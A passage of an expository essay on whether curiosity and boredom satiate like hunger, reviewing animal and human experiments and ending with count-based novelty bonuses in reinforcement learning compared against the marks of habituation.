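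A monkey kept in a box for eight hours has no company and little room to move, as well as nothing to look at, so it may open the door because it is lonely or anxious. The monkeys did not learn to open a door onto a large dog, or to press a lever for recordings of other monkeys under attack. This is consistent with the anxiety explanation, because neither should work as a reward if looking out relieves anxiety. Alternatively, the monkeys may have been curious but too frightened to look. Fear can hide curiosity. Young chimpanzees back away from strange objects at first and investigate them more and more as they get used to meeting new things.

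Mice, rats and monkeys kept in the dark will repeatedly press a lever for a flash of light, which offers neither company nor escape. Monkeys press more the longer they have been in the dark, up to eight hours, and Butler reports comparable results in people. He considered these results more convincing than his own experiment with the door. Animals that have had little or no visual experience for the first months of life press for light at an extraordinary rate. The light can hardly be a substitute for seeing things, because they have seen little or nothing, but such an upbringing may affect much more than their appetite for light.

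So the behaviour returns after deprivation, and longer deprivation increases it. The evidence that it also satiates is weaker. Animals press for light less as a session goes on, less in a box that is already bright, and less after watching an irregularly flashing light. Butler describes all this as satiation, but habituation could explain most of it, as it did in the light experiment by Lloyd and colleagues. A flash also changes the scene less in a bright box than in a dark one.

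Changing the object would also help distinguish satiation from habituation. If the drive is for stimulation in general, an animal sated with light should also be less interested in sounds and objects. The rats resumed sniffing as soon as they got a second object, which fits habituation better.

The best candidate for a set point comes from rats that controlled the lighting in their own cages and gave themselves a nearly constant amount of light every day. Butler took this as a sign of a homeostatic mechanism, which would place light in the same category as food and water. But a constant total is not enough to show this. The mice of Rossi and colleagues also kept to a steady rate of brain stimulation, which meets no bodily need, and a rat with regular habits might switch the light on for about the same time each day without regulating the amount. If rats do regulate it, they should take more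 light than usual after a day of enforced darkness and less after a day of enforced light.

Light can also be unpleasant. Marx, Henderson and Roberts reported in 1955 that rats stop working for a light if it is too bright. Such a light is unpleasant from the first exposure, whereas the fifth meal in the worked example was unpleasant only because of the four before it.

### White's objection

In 1959 the psychologist Robert White criticised in detail the practice of naming a new drive for each kind of exploration. His central point, as Oudeyer and Kaplan summarise it, was that exploration is not homeostatic. Hunger responds to a disturbance in the body, but a rat sniffing a wooden block is not short of anything. White proposed that animals and people are motivated to deal effectively with their surroundings. Intropsych's *Competence Motivation* adds that he thought such motives are never really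 satisfied, and that they improve an animal's abilities instead of regulating a bodily process. This makes them much closer to Reid's desires than to his appetites.

Naming a drive can also be circular. An experimenter might say that a rat approaches a strange object because of a curiosity drive, but would have said fear if the rat had run away. The drive explains nothing if the only evidence for it is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Novelty raises the same difficulty if the rat's behaviour is the only evidence that an object is new to it, and the experimenter's own judgement may be wrong. A wooden block may be less strange to a laboratory rat than the experimenter assumes, because the rat's food often comes in hard, pale, rectangular pellets. Hunger avoids the problem because an experimenter can count the hours since the last meal before seeing how much the animal eats.

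The deprivation experiments provide a similar measure for exploration. Butler decided in advance whether to shut the monkeys in for two, four or eight hours, and they opened the door more often after longer confinement. This answers the charge of circularity well, but answers White only in part. It shows that something in the monkey changed during confinement, but not that the monkey had run short of some internal quantity that looking out restored. For hunger, physiologists can measure blood glucose and energy stores as well as hours without food.

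Animals also explore without first being confined for hours. A defender of the stimulation drive could reply that a standard laboratory cage is so dull that the animal in it is always slightly deprived. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any rat that explores would then count as deprived.

White's claim that the motive is never satisfied also needs qualifying. Rats stop investigating an object, usually within minutes, but they seem to remain ready to investigate the next one. Hobbes similarly thought that the desire for knowledge persists after each answer.

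Harlow disagreed with Hull for a different reason. He thought exploration was evidence against drive reduction altogether, because looking out of a window reduces no physiological need. But if a monkey has a drive to see, then seeing presumably reduces it. Harlow's proposal therefore still implies a form of drive reduction, but one without a bodily need.

His account also has a problem of timing. He held that things outside the animal arouse the drive to explore. But the monkey in Butler's box had to push the door before it could see anything, so the view could not have made it push. Something already affecting the monkey inside the box must have prompted it, perhaps the lack of anything to see, noise from the colony, unease at being alone, or the memory of earlier views.

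### Does boredom push or novelty pull?

Psychologists disagreed about what motivated the animals. Daniel Berlyne thought that novel things arouse a curiosity drive and that exploring them reduces it. Myers and Miller suggested in 1954 that monotony produces a boredom drive, which any change relieves. In *Curiosity and Exploratory Behavior* (1965), Harry Fowler proposed that animals are motivated both by boredom and by an incentive, the change they have learned to expect. Butler favored the idea of a drive for stimulation.

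| Account | What builds up beforehand | What rewards the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity drive (Berlyne) | Nothing, until something novel appears | The fall in curiosity as the animal explores |
| Boredom drive (Myers and Miller) | Boredom with the present surroundings | Relief from monotony |
| Boredom and incentive (Fowler) | Boredom with the present surroundings | A change, worth more the larger it is |
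| Stimulation drive (Butler) | A need for sensory input | Light, sound, touch or a change in them |

Myers and Miller found that rats would learn to touch a door to get into the other half of a two-compartment box, even though neither side had food. The boredom drive explains this consistently with Hull's theory, because the rat works to reduce something unpleasant, as it does when it eats. It also explains why a monkey pushes a door before it can see what is behind it.

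The rats in such experiments may have wanted something other than variety, though. An open door also gives a rat more space, an escape from confinement and a chance to run, and other experiments have shown that running can be a reward in itself. Chapman and Levy took account of the extra space in 1957 and found that novelty was still rewarding, but only when the animals were not hungry.

Boredom alone can explain why an animal leaves a place, but not why chimpanzees generally spend more time handling objects with varied parts than plain ones. Fowler's incentive explains this preference, at least when the animal has had a chance to learn what to expect. On his account, if two rats have spent equally long in the same dull box, the one that has learned to expect a larger change should work harder. The incentive explains less well why an animal approaches something it has never met before, since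 the animal cannot yet have learned that the thing is worth approaching.

Butler accepted that a curiosity drive could account for most of the results, but he objected to the word "curiosity" because it implies a wish to learn about the world, which the experiments did not establish. An animal that seeks stimulation will learn things whether or not it wants to. He therefore proposed a general drive for sensory stimulation, which grows with deprivation, and a drive for changes in stimulation, which rises and falls from second to second.

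His best evidence came from monkeys that could look at either of two films with the same content. They looked at each film about equally often, but they watched for longer when the film was in focus, brighter, the right way up, in colour and at normal speed. None of these qualities makes a film more novel. Humphrey's distinction may reconcile this with curiosity, since brightness and colour are among the qualities that give monkeys lasting pleasure. A blurred film also contains less to learn. The results show that novelty is not the whole explanation, but they do not rule out an interest in information.

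The stimulation drive also has to involve more than wanting a certain quantity of light. If that were all animals wanted, an unchanging lamp would satisfy them, but chimpanzees look at a newly lit panel and very soon turn to other things. Butler needed the second drive, for change, to explain this. That drive is already quite close to curiosity, although he didn't claim that animals want to learn.

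In *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity*, Kidd and Hayden (2015) provisionally describe curiosity as a drive state for information and leave the motive open, allowing that animals may want information for several overlapping reasons. An observer cannot easily tell whether a monkey that works for a view of the laboratory wants the view for its own sake or because it expects to see something useful.

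Needs compete in Keramati and Gutkin's model, so if stimulation is another need of the same kind, hunger should make it less rewarding. About twenty studies of hungry rats had inconsistent results, partly because many measured how much the rats ran rather than how much they investigated. Butler concluded from the better-controlled studies that hunger and thirst probably increase curiosity. Forgays and Levin likewise found in 1959 that hungry rats pressed more for light, but in Chapman and Levy's experiment hunger eliminated the effect of novelty. If Butler was right, exploration does not compete with hunger as another need would, perhaps because a hungry animal that explores is more likely to find food.

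The experiments show that animals don't explore only because they are hungry, and that rats don't alternate only because they are tired of turning the same way. But most of the experiments put an animal somewhere dull and then offered it a way out, which it would take whether it was bored or attracted to novelty. A more informative experiment would keep an animal in varied surroundings and then give it a new object. If boredom is the only motive, the animal should ignore the object.

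Sheldon (1969) gave animals a choice between a familiar source of stimulation and a comparable novel one. In an unfamiliar setting, they preferred the familiar source. Once they were used to the setting, they preferred the novel source, but when the experimenter added more novelty, their preference tended to shift back to the familiar one. This suggests that animals seek a moderate level of novelty, because a drive that always pushed them towards novelty would not produce this reversal.

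## Do people seek a preferred level of stimulation, and can they have enough information?

The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb (1955) had already proposed, in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, that animals and people function best at a moderate level of arousal. They like extra stimulation only when their arousal is below that level. This would explain why Sheldon's animals switched between the familiar and the novel.

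### Arousal with a set point

In Hebb's account, signals from the senses reach the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, by two routes. A fast, direct route carries information about the surroundings. A slow route runs through the brain stem, where signals mix so much that they carry no message, but they keep the cortex alert enough to use the information from the fast route. Hebb identified activity on the slow route with drive, because it supplies energy without direction.

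When arousal is low, extra stimulation helps the cortex sustain its current activity, so the animal tends to repeat the behaviour that produced the stimulation. When arousal is high, extra stimulation disrupts that behaviour, perhaps by setting off irrelevant responses. A graph of how well the animal functions against its arousal would look like an upside-down U. Hebb thought the rising side explained why people enjoy thrillers, card games and mild danger. As evidence for the falling side, he cited a study of people caught in fires and floods, in which 12 to 25 per cent acted intelligently and about as many were confused, screaming or too anxious to move.

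His most striking evidence came from an experiment by Bexton, Heron and Scott, who paid Canadian students 20 dollars a day, plus room and board, to do nothing. The students saw nothing, and heard and touched very little, for 24 hours a day. They were content for perhaps four to eight hours, then became increasingly unhappy and wanted almost any kind of stimulation. Some could ask for a recorded talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol, and a student might ask for it 15 to 20 times in 30 hours. Another student, who needed the money, left for a hard-labour job that paid seven or eight dollars a day.

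In work reported in the early 1960s, Jones and colleagues kept volunteers in the dark and let them press buttons to see sequences of flashing lights. The volunteers preferred the less predictable sequences, which suggests that they wanted information as well as light.

Hebb's theory gives curiosity something like a set point, although a curious person isn't short of anything in the blood. Suppose arousal runs from 0 to 10, a person functions best at 5, and a puzzle adds 2. The puzzle should attract someone at 2, because it moves them to 4, closer to the set point, but it should be unpleasant for someone at 6, because it moves them to 8, further from it. The fifth meal in Keramati and Gutkin's model became a punishment in the same way. Sheldon's animals also fit the theory if being in an unfamiliar place had already raised their arousal. White objected that exploration is not homeostatic,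 but the theory requires only a regulated variable somewhere in the nervous system.

Stimulation does not satisfy people for as long as food does. A large lunch prevents hunger for hours, but someone who has spent the morning reading a gripping novel can be bored ten minutes after putting it down. A preferred level of arousal limits how much stimulation a person wants at any moment, but does very little to limit how much they will want later in the day.

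The theory also doesn't explain boredom well. If boredom were just low arousal, bored people should feel sleepy, but Seiler and Dan report that they often feel agitated and empty at the same time. Even if the agitation comes from searching for something to do, people are then sometimes highly aroused and still want more stimulation, which is the opposite of what the curve predicts. The theory is also hard to test without an independent measure of arousal, because one can say that anyone who seeks excitement was below their set point and anyone who avoids it was above.

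Hebb himself described a case that a simple scale of novelty can't explain. A young chimpanzee that knew two of its attendants, and welcomed both, was terrified when it saw one of them wearing the other's coat. It had seen both the person and the coat before, but was upset because they did not go together. Hebb admitted that only some mild threats and puzzles are attractive, and that psychologists still had to work out which. Joseph McVicker Hunt, an American psychologist who wrote about motivation in the 1960s, thought instead that people look for a moderate mismatch between what they expect and what they find.

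### Wanting anything and wanting one thing

Daniel Berlyne, who had proposed the curiosity drive, distinguished *diversive* exploration, the search for any stimulation, from *specific* exploration, the search for one missing piece of information. A student who asks for the same children's talk 15 times is doing the first, because almost anything to listen to will do, while a person who wants the name of an actor they can't remember is doing the second.

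*Piquing Curiosity* (McNeely-White and Cleary, 2023) describes two of Berlyne's experiments on specific curiosity. In one, he showed people a normal animal next to an altered version, such as a tiger with a camel's body, and they tended to look longer at the altered one. In the other, published in 1954, he gave people a quiz about invertebrates and asked which answers they most wanted to know. They were most curious about the questions that felt most familiar, and after reading the correct answers, they were better at remembering the ones they had wanted to know. Berlyne thought that a familiar subject creates more conflict because people notice that something is missing from what they already know.

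Optimal arousal explains diversive exploration much better than specific exploration. If the people taking the quiz had only wanted more arousal, an equally surprising fact about a different subject should have satisfied them as well. Berlyne saw specific curiosity as an unpleasant uncertainty, which explains why they wanted a particular answer but not why anyone looks for questions.

### A gap that grows as it fills

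In *The psychology of curiosity*, the economist and psychologist George Loewenstein (1994) argued that the theories of the 1960s in general did not adequately explain why people choose to become curious, and did not specify which situations make them so. He proposed that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know.

This looks like hunger with knowledge in place of energy, but the target moves. Someone who has never heard of a murder case does not want to know anything about it. Once they learn that the victim's brother has disappeared, they suddenly want to know a great deal. Suppose the case contains ten facts. With invented numbers, the reader's curiosity might go like this:

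| Facts known | Facts the reader wants to know | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The first two facts make the reader more curious because they raise the target more than they add to the reader's knowledge, so the gap widens. After that, the target barely moves and each new fact narrows the gap, as each meal reduced the deficit in the earlier example, until the reader's curiosity is satisfied. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, by contrast, the set point for energy does not change, however much the animal eats.

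Loewenstein's objection is a problem for any theory in which curiosity is unpleasant, including his own, because people choose to become curious. Someone who buys a detective novel, for example, pays to be kept from an answer. In the homeostatic model, an animal that first made itself hungrier earned less reward than one that ate straight away, so if curiosity worked like hunger in that model, nobody would buy the novel.

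One explanation is that the solution gives more pleasure than the suspense takes away. But Loewenstein also noted that satisfying curiosity tends to be disappointing. Both can be true only if readers expect more pleasure from the ending than they get, and repeat the mistake with the next book. This is possible, since people can want something much more than they like it once they have it. Hebb's simpler explanation is that being mildly puzzled is itself pleasant.

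According to McNeely-White and Cleary's review, Litman and Jimerson distinguished curiosity as a feeling of interest, which is enjoyable, from curiosity as a feeling of deprivation, which is more intense and pushes people harder to find the answer. Allowing for both kinds probably describes people's experience better than allowing for only one, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a psychologist can attribute any pleasant case to interest and any unpleasant case to deprivation.

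Most of the evidence suggests that a little knowledge makes people more curious. People are more curious when they have some of the relevant information, know a lot about the subject, or have the answer on the tip of their tongue. Seiler and Dan cite studies in which people rated themselves as more curious after they had started to fill a gap in their knowledge than before.

McNeely-White and Cleary tested whether feeling close to an answer is enough to make people curious. They gave people cues for things they had learned earlier. When people could not recall the answer, the cue sometimes still produced déjà vu, or the equivalent feeling for sounds. On those occasions people rated themselves as more curious and spent more of a limited supply of points or similar resources on finding out the answer. They also searched their memories for longer and came up with more wrong information. Feeling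 close to an answer can therefore make people curious even when it does not lead them to the right one.

These results pose a problem if curiosity is a deprivation, because it should then be strongest when the gap is largest, which is at two facts in the table. McNeely-White and Cleary instead read the theory as saying that a smaller gap means more curiosity, so the reader who knows nine facts out of ten is the most curious. Studies of answers on the tip of the tongue support this reading. However, Seiler and Dan cite several studies in which curiosity peaked at an intermediate level of uncertainty, and someone with nine facts out of ten should not be very uncertain. The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to, since a person can feel sure that they are about to remember a name and still have no idea what it is.

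If the closeness reading is right, curiosity rises until the last fact arrives and then disappears, whereas hunger tapers off during a meal. On either reading, getting the answer ends curiosity about that question.

### Boredom as a shortage of incoming information

Seiler and Dan compare boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite, a distinction that closely matches Berlyne's between diversive and specific exploration. They think boredom depends on how much information a person is taking in at the moment, and hardly at all on how much they already know. Curiosity depends on particular gaps in the person's knowledge and can arise almost anywhere. When people are bored, time drags and their attention drifts, whereas time passes quickly when they are curious. Seiler and Dan therefore argue that nobody can be bored and curious at the same time, although boredom can turn into curiosity as soon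 as the surroundings change.

They also explain why too much variety can be boring. A screen of random dots is completely unpredictable, so it contains a lot of information in the mathematical sense. But the viewer can't interpret any of it, and takes in as little as from a blank wall. This produces another upside-down U, without appealing to arousal. The two theories make different predictions past the peak of the curve. Someone watching random dots should want to take in more information, whereas someone above Hebb's preferred level should want less stimulation. Both probably happen. The random dots are a good example of boredom, and the fires and floods are a good example of overload.

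The comparison with hunger is weaker in two respects. Seiler and Dan say that almost any food satisfies hunger, but the Oxford students who had eaten their fill of one food still wanted another. Also, a well-fed person can go without food for a day because the body stores energy, but having read a lot doesn't keep someone from getting bored in an empty room. In this respect boredom is more like the need for air, which continues however much a person has already breathed. In the Nautilus article *Curiosity depends on what you already know*, Loewenstein instead compares boredom to the tingling in a foot that someone has sat on for too long. He thinks it is a signal that part of the brain is going unused.

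Seiler and Dan predict that people who are easily bored but not very curious will know a little about many unrelated things. People who are very curious but seldom bored should know a few subjects in great detail. People who are both easily bored and very curious should have broad, well-connected knowledge, and those who are neither should not know much. To test this, researchers could measure how easily people get bored and how curious they are, then map their knowledge by asking them how closely pairs of words are related.

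One study of people browsing an online encyclopedia found two types of reader, those who jumped between very different articles and those who stayed among related ones. Seiler and Dan attribute the jumping to boredom and the staying to curiosity. But someone who reads about glaciers and then about opera may just be curious about both, so the browsing pattern alone is weak evidence for their theory. Questionnaire results are also inconsistent. In some studies, people who are easily bored are less curious than average, and in others they are more curious, with correlations from about −0.3 to +0.5.

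### Choosing between one picture and hundreds

Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, measured how strongly people avoid monotony. Participants repeatedly chose between two buttons. After each choice they saw a picture of an ordinary object or heard a single word, with no reward or punishment. In the main condition, one button always produced the same picture or word, while the other drew on a library of 449 pictures or 300 words.

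Participants came to prefer the varied button within a few dozen choices. They then chose it about 80 per cent of the time for the rest of the 300 choices, so there was no sign that they were getting enough variety.

The varied pictures did not cure their boredom, though. Among 201 participants, the average boredom rating rose from 35 per cent of the scale before the task to 91 per cent after it, whichever buttons they had chosen. Part of this rise must come from the stretches in which both buttons were monotonous, which the experimenters included for comparison. But a long series of unrelated pictures is also not very interesting, so if boredom is a kind of hunger, the varied button did little to satisfy it.

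Seiler and colleagues wanted to show that boredom, not curiosity, drove the choices. Participants described the task as unpleasant and unexciting, which matched how they imagined boredom but not how they imagined curiosity. In one group of 53 people, those who reported more boredom avoided the monotonous button more, though the correlation was fairly weak (0.32). Participants rated the task as a whole, so the ratings leave open whether slight curiosity guided individual choices.

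A further experiment with 148 people varied the size of both libraries. The researchers measured variety by *entropy*, the average unpredictability of a sequence in bits. When each picture comes at random from a library of $N$, the entropy is $\log_2 N$, which is 0 bits for a library of one, 3 bits for eight and 6 bits for 64. People avoided the less varied side much more when choosing between libraries of 8 and 1 than between libraries of 64 and 8, even though the difference was 3 bits in both cases.

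Seiler and colleagues explain choices by the entropy of the pictures each person has actually seen. After 20 pictures from the library of eight, that entropy averages about 2.7 bits. After 20 pictures from the library of 64, it can't exceed $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, the value when all 20 are different. So the library of eight gives about 2.7 bits more than the library of one, which has zero entropy, but the library of 64 gives at most about 1.6 bits more than the library of eight. People seem to respond to the variety they have seen so far rather than to the full variety of the library.

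These findings all concern low levels of stimulation. Every picture showed something recognisable, so the experiment did not test whether people would avoid variety they couldn't make sense of.

### Electric shocks for something to do

Some people will apparently choose pain over monotony. In *Just Think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) asked people to sit alone for 6 to 15 minutes with nothing to do but think. In one of their 11 studies, students first felt an electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. They then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that would give them the same shock. Of those who had said they would pay, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women pressed the button at least once, and one man pressed it 190 times.

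Wilson and his colleagues concluded that being alone with one's thoughts is unpleasant enough to drive people to hurt themselves, but their other results are milder. In the six laboratory studies without a shock button, people rated their enjoyment at 5.1 on average on a nine-point scale, just above the middle. At home, people who read, listened to music or surfed the web rated their enjoyment at 6.9 on average, compared with 3.2 for those who only thought, but each group had only 15 people. People can also prefer one activity without finding the other unpleasant, and Hebb's students were content with almost no stimulation for several hours.

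In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) repeated the shock study in four experiments with 254 people and came to a different conclusion. They first adjusted the shock until each person found it slightly painful. In the first experiment, participants had separate buttons for the familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one and one of random strength. Of 70 participants, 62 shocked themselves, and most of those 62 tried every kind. If participants had only wanted to escape from thinking, they should have kept to the mildest shock.

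In the third experiment, one button did nothing, and 88 per cent of participants still gave themselves shocks. In the fourth, some participants were helped to think pleasant thoughts and others unpleasant ones, but this made no significant difference to how many shocked themselves. Eder and colleagues concluded that many participants were curious about the shocks.

This is good evidence against the idea that people were escaping from their thoughts. It is weaker evidence against boredom as the explanation, because pressing a button that does nothing does little to relieve monotony. People who were more bored gave themselves more shocks in the first experiment, but this was not true in the other three.

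The second experiment should have been the best test of curiosity, because participants sampled every shock beforehand. The proportion who shocked themselves fell from 88.6 to 79.7 per cent, as one would expect if the samples had satisfied some people's curiosity. Eder and colleagues report this fall as statistically significant, but their result is what one gets by treating 88.6 per cent as an exact figure rather than an estimate from 70 people. An ordinary comparison of the two groups gives a probability of roughly 0.1 that a fall this large would arise by chance. The typical participant also took more shocks, with the median rising from 10 to 22. Sampling may have satisfied a few people, but it didn't reduce the appetite for shocks among the rest.

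The timing of the presses is more informative. In the third and fourth experiments, people pressed most in the first few minutes and progressively less after that. If boredom had been the main cause, they should have pressed more over time. We would expect a decline if they were satisfying their curiosity or getting used to the shocks. The experimenters could have introduced a new kind of shock, or a buzzer, after ten minutes to distinguish these explanations from a general loss of interest in stimulation.

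### Curiosity and hunger side by side

*Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020) compared the two drives directly. Participants who had gone without food for a while watched short films of magic tricks and rated their curiosity about the solution, or looked at pictures of food and rated how much they wanted to eat it. A wheel of fortune then showed the odds of a gamble. If they gambled and won, they might see the solution or get the food after the experiment, but if they lost, they could expect an electric shock.

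In the first experiment, with 32 people, curiosity and desire for food had almost the same effect on willingness to gamble. The same rise in rating multiplied the odds of accepting by about 3.2 for tricks and 3.1 for food. A second experiment, with 29 people, ruled out the possibility that curious people thought they were more likely to win. Among 61 people who did the task in a brain scanner, some with trivia questions in place of tricks, desire for food had a stronger effect than curiosity. When people accepted either kind of gamble, activity increased in the striatum, a region involved in wanting rewards.

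Curiosity about a useless secret can be strong enough for people to risk pain, and it seems to involve some of the same mechanisms as hunger. That makes it a reward, but the experiment doesn't show whether it satiates like one. The participants didn't learn any secrets until the end, so they couldn't show whether they valued the tenth less than the first. Revealing the solutions and feeding the participants during the experiment would allow a much better comparison of curiosity and hunger.

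Unsatisfied curiosity may even make people hungrier. Scientific American's *How Curiosity Makes You Crave* describes work by the marketing researchers Wiggin, Reimann and Jain, who think people left without an answer turn to other rewards, such as rich food or expensive purchases. If they are right, curiosity does not compete with hunger the way another need would in Keramati and Gutkin's model. That would agree with Butler's conclusion about hungry animals.

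### One question at a time

Information evidently can satisfy people. Someone who has learned how a magic trick works doesn't need to ask again, though this settles only that one question. In notes on Loewenstein's paper, Boris Smus contrasts curiosity, which people satisfy one subject at a time, with the general fullness that follows a meal. *The demand for and avoidance of information* similarly describes curiosity as a desire to answer specific questions that have caught a person's attention.

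The general attraction to new things lasts much longer. Trying something new often makes sense because it might turn out to be good, but Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008), in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, found that people were drawn to unfamiliar options even when familiarity had nothing to do with how well an option paid. Since the attraction doesn't depend on a reward, a lack of rewards may not be enough to stop it.

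People also seek information that may upset them. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, note that people have a strong urge to find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently, even though the answer can fill them with regret. But *The demand for and avoidance of information* argues that people avoid information about things they don't like thinking about. In a sense, they have had enough of the subject, but because it is painful rather than because they are sated.

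Whether curiosity about a subject ever runs out depends partly on how many new questions each answer raises. Call the average number $r$. Starting from one question, the expected total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots$$

If every second answer raises one new question, $r$ is 0.5 and the total is 2. If $r$ is 0.9, the total is 10. If $r$ is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. The secret of a magic trick probably raises few further questions, while an answer in biology often raises several. This is also why greater knowledge can increase curiosity even though each answer settles one question.

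Even when $r$ is small and a subject is exhausted, boredom will lead the person to look for another. The view that curiosity ends question by question while the general tendency continues therefore fits the evidence quite well, although the evidence that the tendency continues comes from experiments that lasted hours or at most a few days. A useful experiment would answer everything people asked for a whole day, on any subject, and then offer them a question about something entirely new. They should be less interested in it than people who had spent an ordinary day if information satiates as food does, but just as interested if curiosity works one question at a time, provided they were not too tired to care.

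## What happens to a count-based novelty bonus as the agent explores?

A count-based bonus gives a machine something like a curiosity that ends one question at a time. The program keeps a count $n(s)$ of its visits to each state $s$, and every visit earns an intrinsic reward of

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where $\beta$ is a number that the designer chooses. With $\beta = 1$, the agent earns 1 on its first visit to a state, 0.5 on its fourth and 0.1 on its hundredth.

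### From counts to pseudo-counts

The bonus uses a square root because an agent's typical error when estimating something from $n$ noisy samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The bonus is therefore largest where the agent's estimates are least reliable. The review *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites an early version of this bonus by Strehl and Littman from 2008, and notes that plain counting is of little use in large worlds. In a video game, for instance, the exact arrangement of pixels may never repeat. Every screen would then have a count of 1, and the bonus would never fade.

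In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues proposed a substitute, the pseudo-count, in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). It relies on a density model, a program that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a screen before it appears, and $\rho'$ its probability just after the model has learned from that appearance. If the model were a simple tally, the screen would have appeared $\hat N$ times out of $\hat n$ before, and one more time out of one more afterwards:

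$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

Solving these two equations gives the pseudo-count:

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

A familiar screen barely changes the model, so its pseudo-count is high. If the screen's probability rises from 0.010 to 0.011, the pseudo-count is about 9.9 and the bonus about 0.32. If it doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, the pseudo-count and the bonus are both about 1. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) uses a simpler approximation, 1 divided by the proportional rise, so a rise of 10 per cent means about ten visits. A screen the agent has never seen can also have a high pseudo-count if it closely resembles earlier ones.

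Georg Ostrovski and colleagues used a neural network as the density model in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017). They note that the theory requires the model to learn more and more slowly. Otherwise, the bonus can stop shrinking. Suppose that each time a screen appears, the model moves its probability a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the way towards 1, so that $\rho' = \rho + \eta(1-\rho)$. The pseudo-count is then $\rho(1-\eta)/\eta$. For a screen that makes up one in every hundred, with $\eta = 0.001$, the pseudo-count stays at about 10 even after a million visits, so the bonus stays at roughly 0.32.

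### A world of one hundred states

Suppose a world has 100 states and the agent visits them in turn, with $\beta = 1$. After 10,000 steps it has been to each state 100 times. The latest visit earned 0.1, and the total so far is

$$100 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt 3} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt{100}}\right) \approx 1{,}859$$

After 1,000,000 steps, the bonus has fallen to 0.01 and the total has reached about 19,854. With $S$ states and $T$ steps, the total is roughly $2\sqrt{ST}$ once the agent has visited each state many times, so it doubles whenever the number of steps quadruples. The total has no upper limit, although the bonus at any single step never exceeds $\beta$.

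The bonus spreads the agent's visits across states, as its designers intend. An agent that stayed in one state for all 10,000 steps would have earned a total bonus of only about 199.

The bonus's unlimited total matters less to an agent that discounts the future. In the earlier example, the agent can keep exploring a hundred states or finish a task worth 50 points, which ends its run. Without discounting, it would never finish the task. With $\gamma = 0.99$, postponing the task by one step reduces its value by 0.5, so the agent gains from delay only while the bonus is above 0.5. It visits every state three times, breaks even on the fourth round, and finishes the task.

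A designer can cap the total by giving a bonus of 1 for the first visit to each state and nothing afterwards. The agent could then earn at most 100 in this world. But the cap also depends on the size of the world. A room with 20 light switches has 1,048,576 possible settings, so an agent that counts each setting as a state could keep earning one-time bonuses by flipping switches for a very long time. In a world that never runs out of new states, an agent that finds one at every step earns 1 per step forever, whether the bonus is one-time or count-based.

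Two other changes to the count matter for the comparison with animals. The program can reset its counts at the start of each episode, which makes novelty episodic, or let them decay slightly at every step.

| Bonus, with β = 1 | Bonus at step 10,000 | Total so far | Bonus at step 1,000,000 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong count | 0.10 | 1,859 | 0.01 | 19,854 |
| First visit only | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
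| Counts reset every 1,000 steps | 0.32 | 5,021 | 0.32 | 502,100 |
| Counts shrink by 0.1% per step | 0.31 | 3,386 | 0.31 | 308,900 |
| A new state at every step | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Resets and decay both keep the bonus from fading, so the total bonus grows in proportion to time. After a million steps, an agent with decaying counts has earned more than 15 times as much as an agent with permanent counts, even though both followed the same route.

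### The ten marks of habituation

A reward that falls with repetition resembles habituation, but psychologists define habituation more strictly. Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* reproduces the nine characteristics that Thompson and Spencer listed in 1966. Rankin reports in *Habituation revisited* that a group of researchers met in 2007 to revise the list and added a tenth characteristic for long-term habituation.

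The table applies the ten marks to a lifelong count, a count that resets each episode, and a neural novelty detector that can forget. For the neural detector, direct evidence exists for only two of the marks, decline and recovery.

| Mark of habituation | Lifelong count | Episodic count | Forgetful neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response falls with repetition | Yes | Yes, within an episode | Usually |
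| It recovers if the stimulus stays away | No | Yes, all at once at the reset | Yes, if the network learns other things meanwhile |
| It falls faster after earlier rounds of decline and recovery | No | No | Unknown |
| It falls faster when repetitions are closer together | No | No | Probably |
| It falls faster for weak stimuli | No | No | Not by design |
| Further repetition after it has bottomed out delays recovery | No | No | Unknown |
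| The decline is specific to the stimulus and others like it | Too specific | Too specific | Yes |
| A different, strong stimulus revives it | No | No | Possibly |
| That revival weakens with repetition | No | No | Unknown |
| Some of the decline lasts for days or weeks | Yes, permanently | No | Partly |

The lifelong count matches habituation best on the first and last marks, but even there its bonus declines differently from an animal's response. Thompson and Spencer found that the response usually falls exponentially, much faster than the bonus, which falls as one over the square root of the count. If a response loses 10 per cent of its strength at each repetition, the responses in an endless unbroken series add up to ten times the first, whereas the total bonus grows without limit. The animal's total would also grow without limit if its response levelled off above zero, which the revised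 list allows.

An exact count is also more specific than an animal's habituation. Montgomery's rats lost interest in objects similar to the one they had explored, whereas visiting one state doesn't change the exact count of any other, however similar. Pseudo-counts are closer to animals because a visit to one state can also raise the pseudo-counts of similar states.

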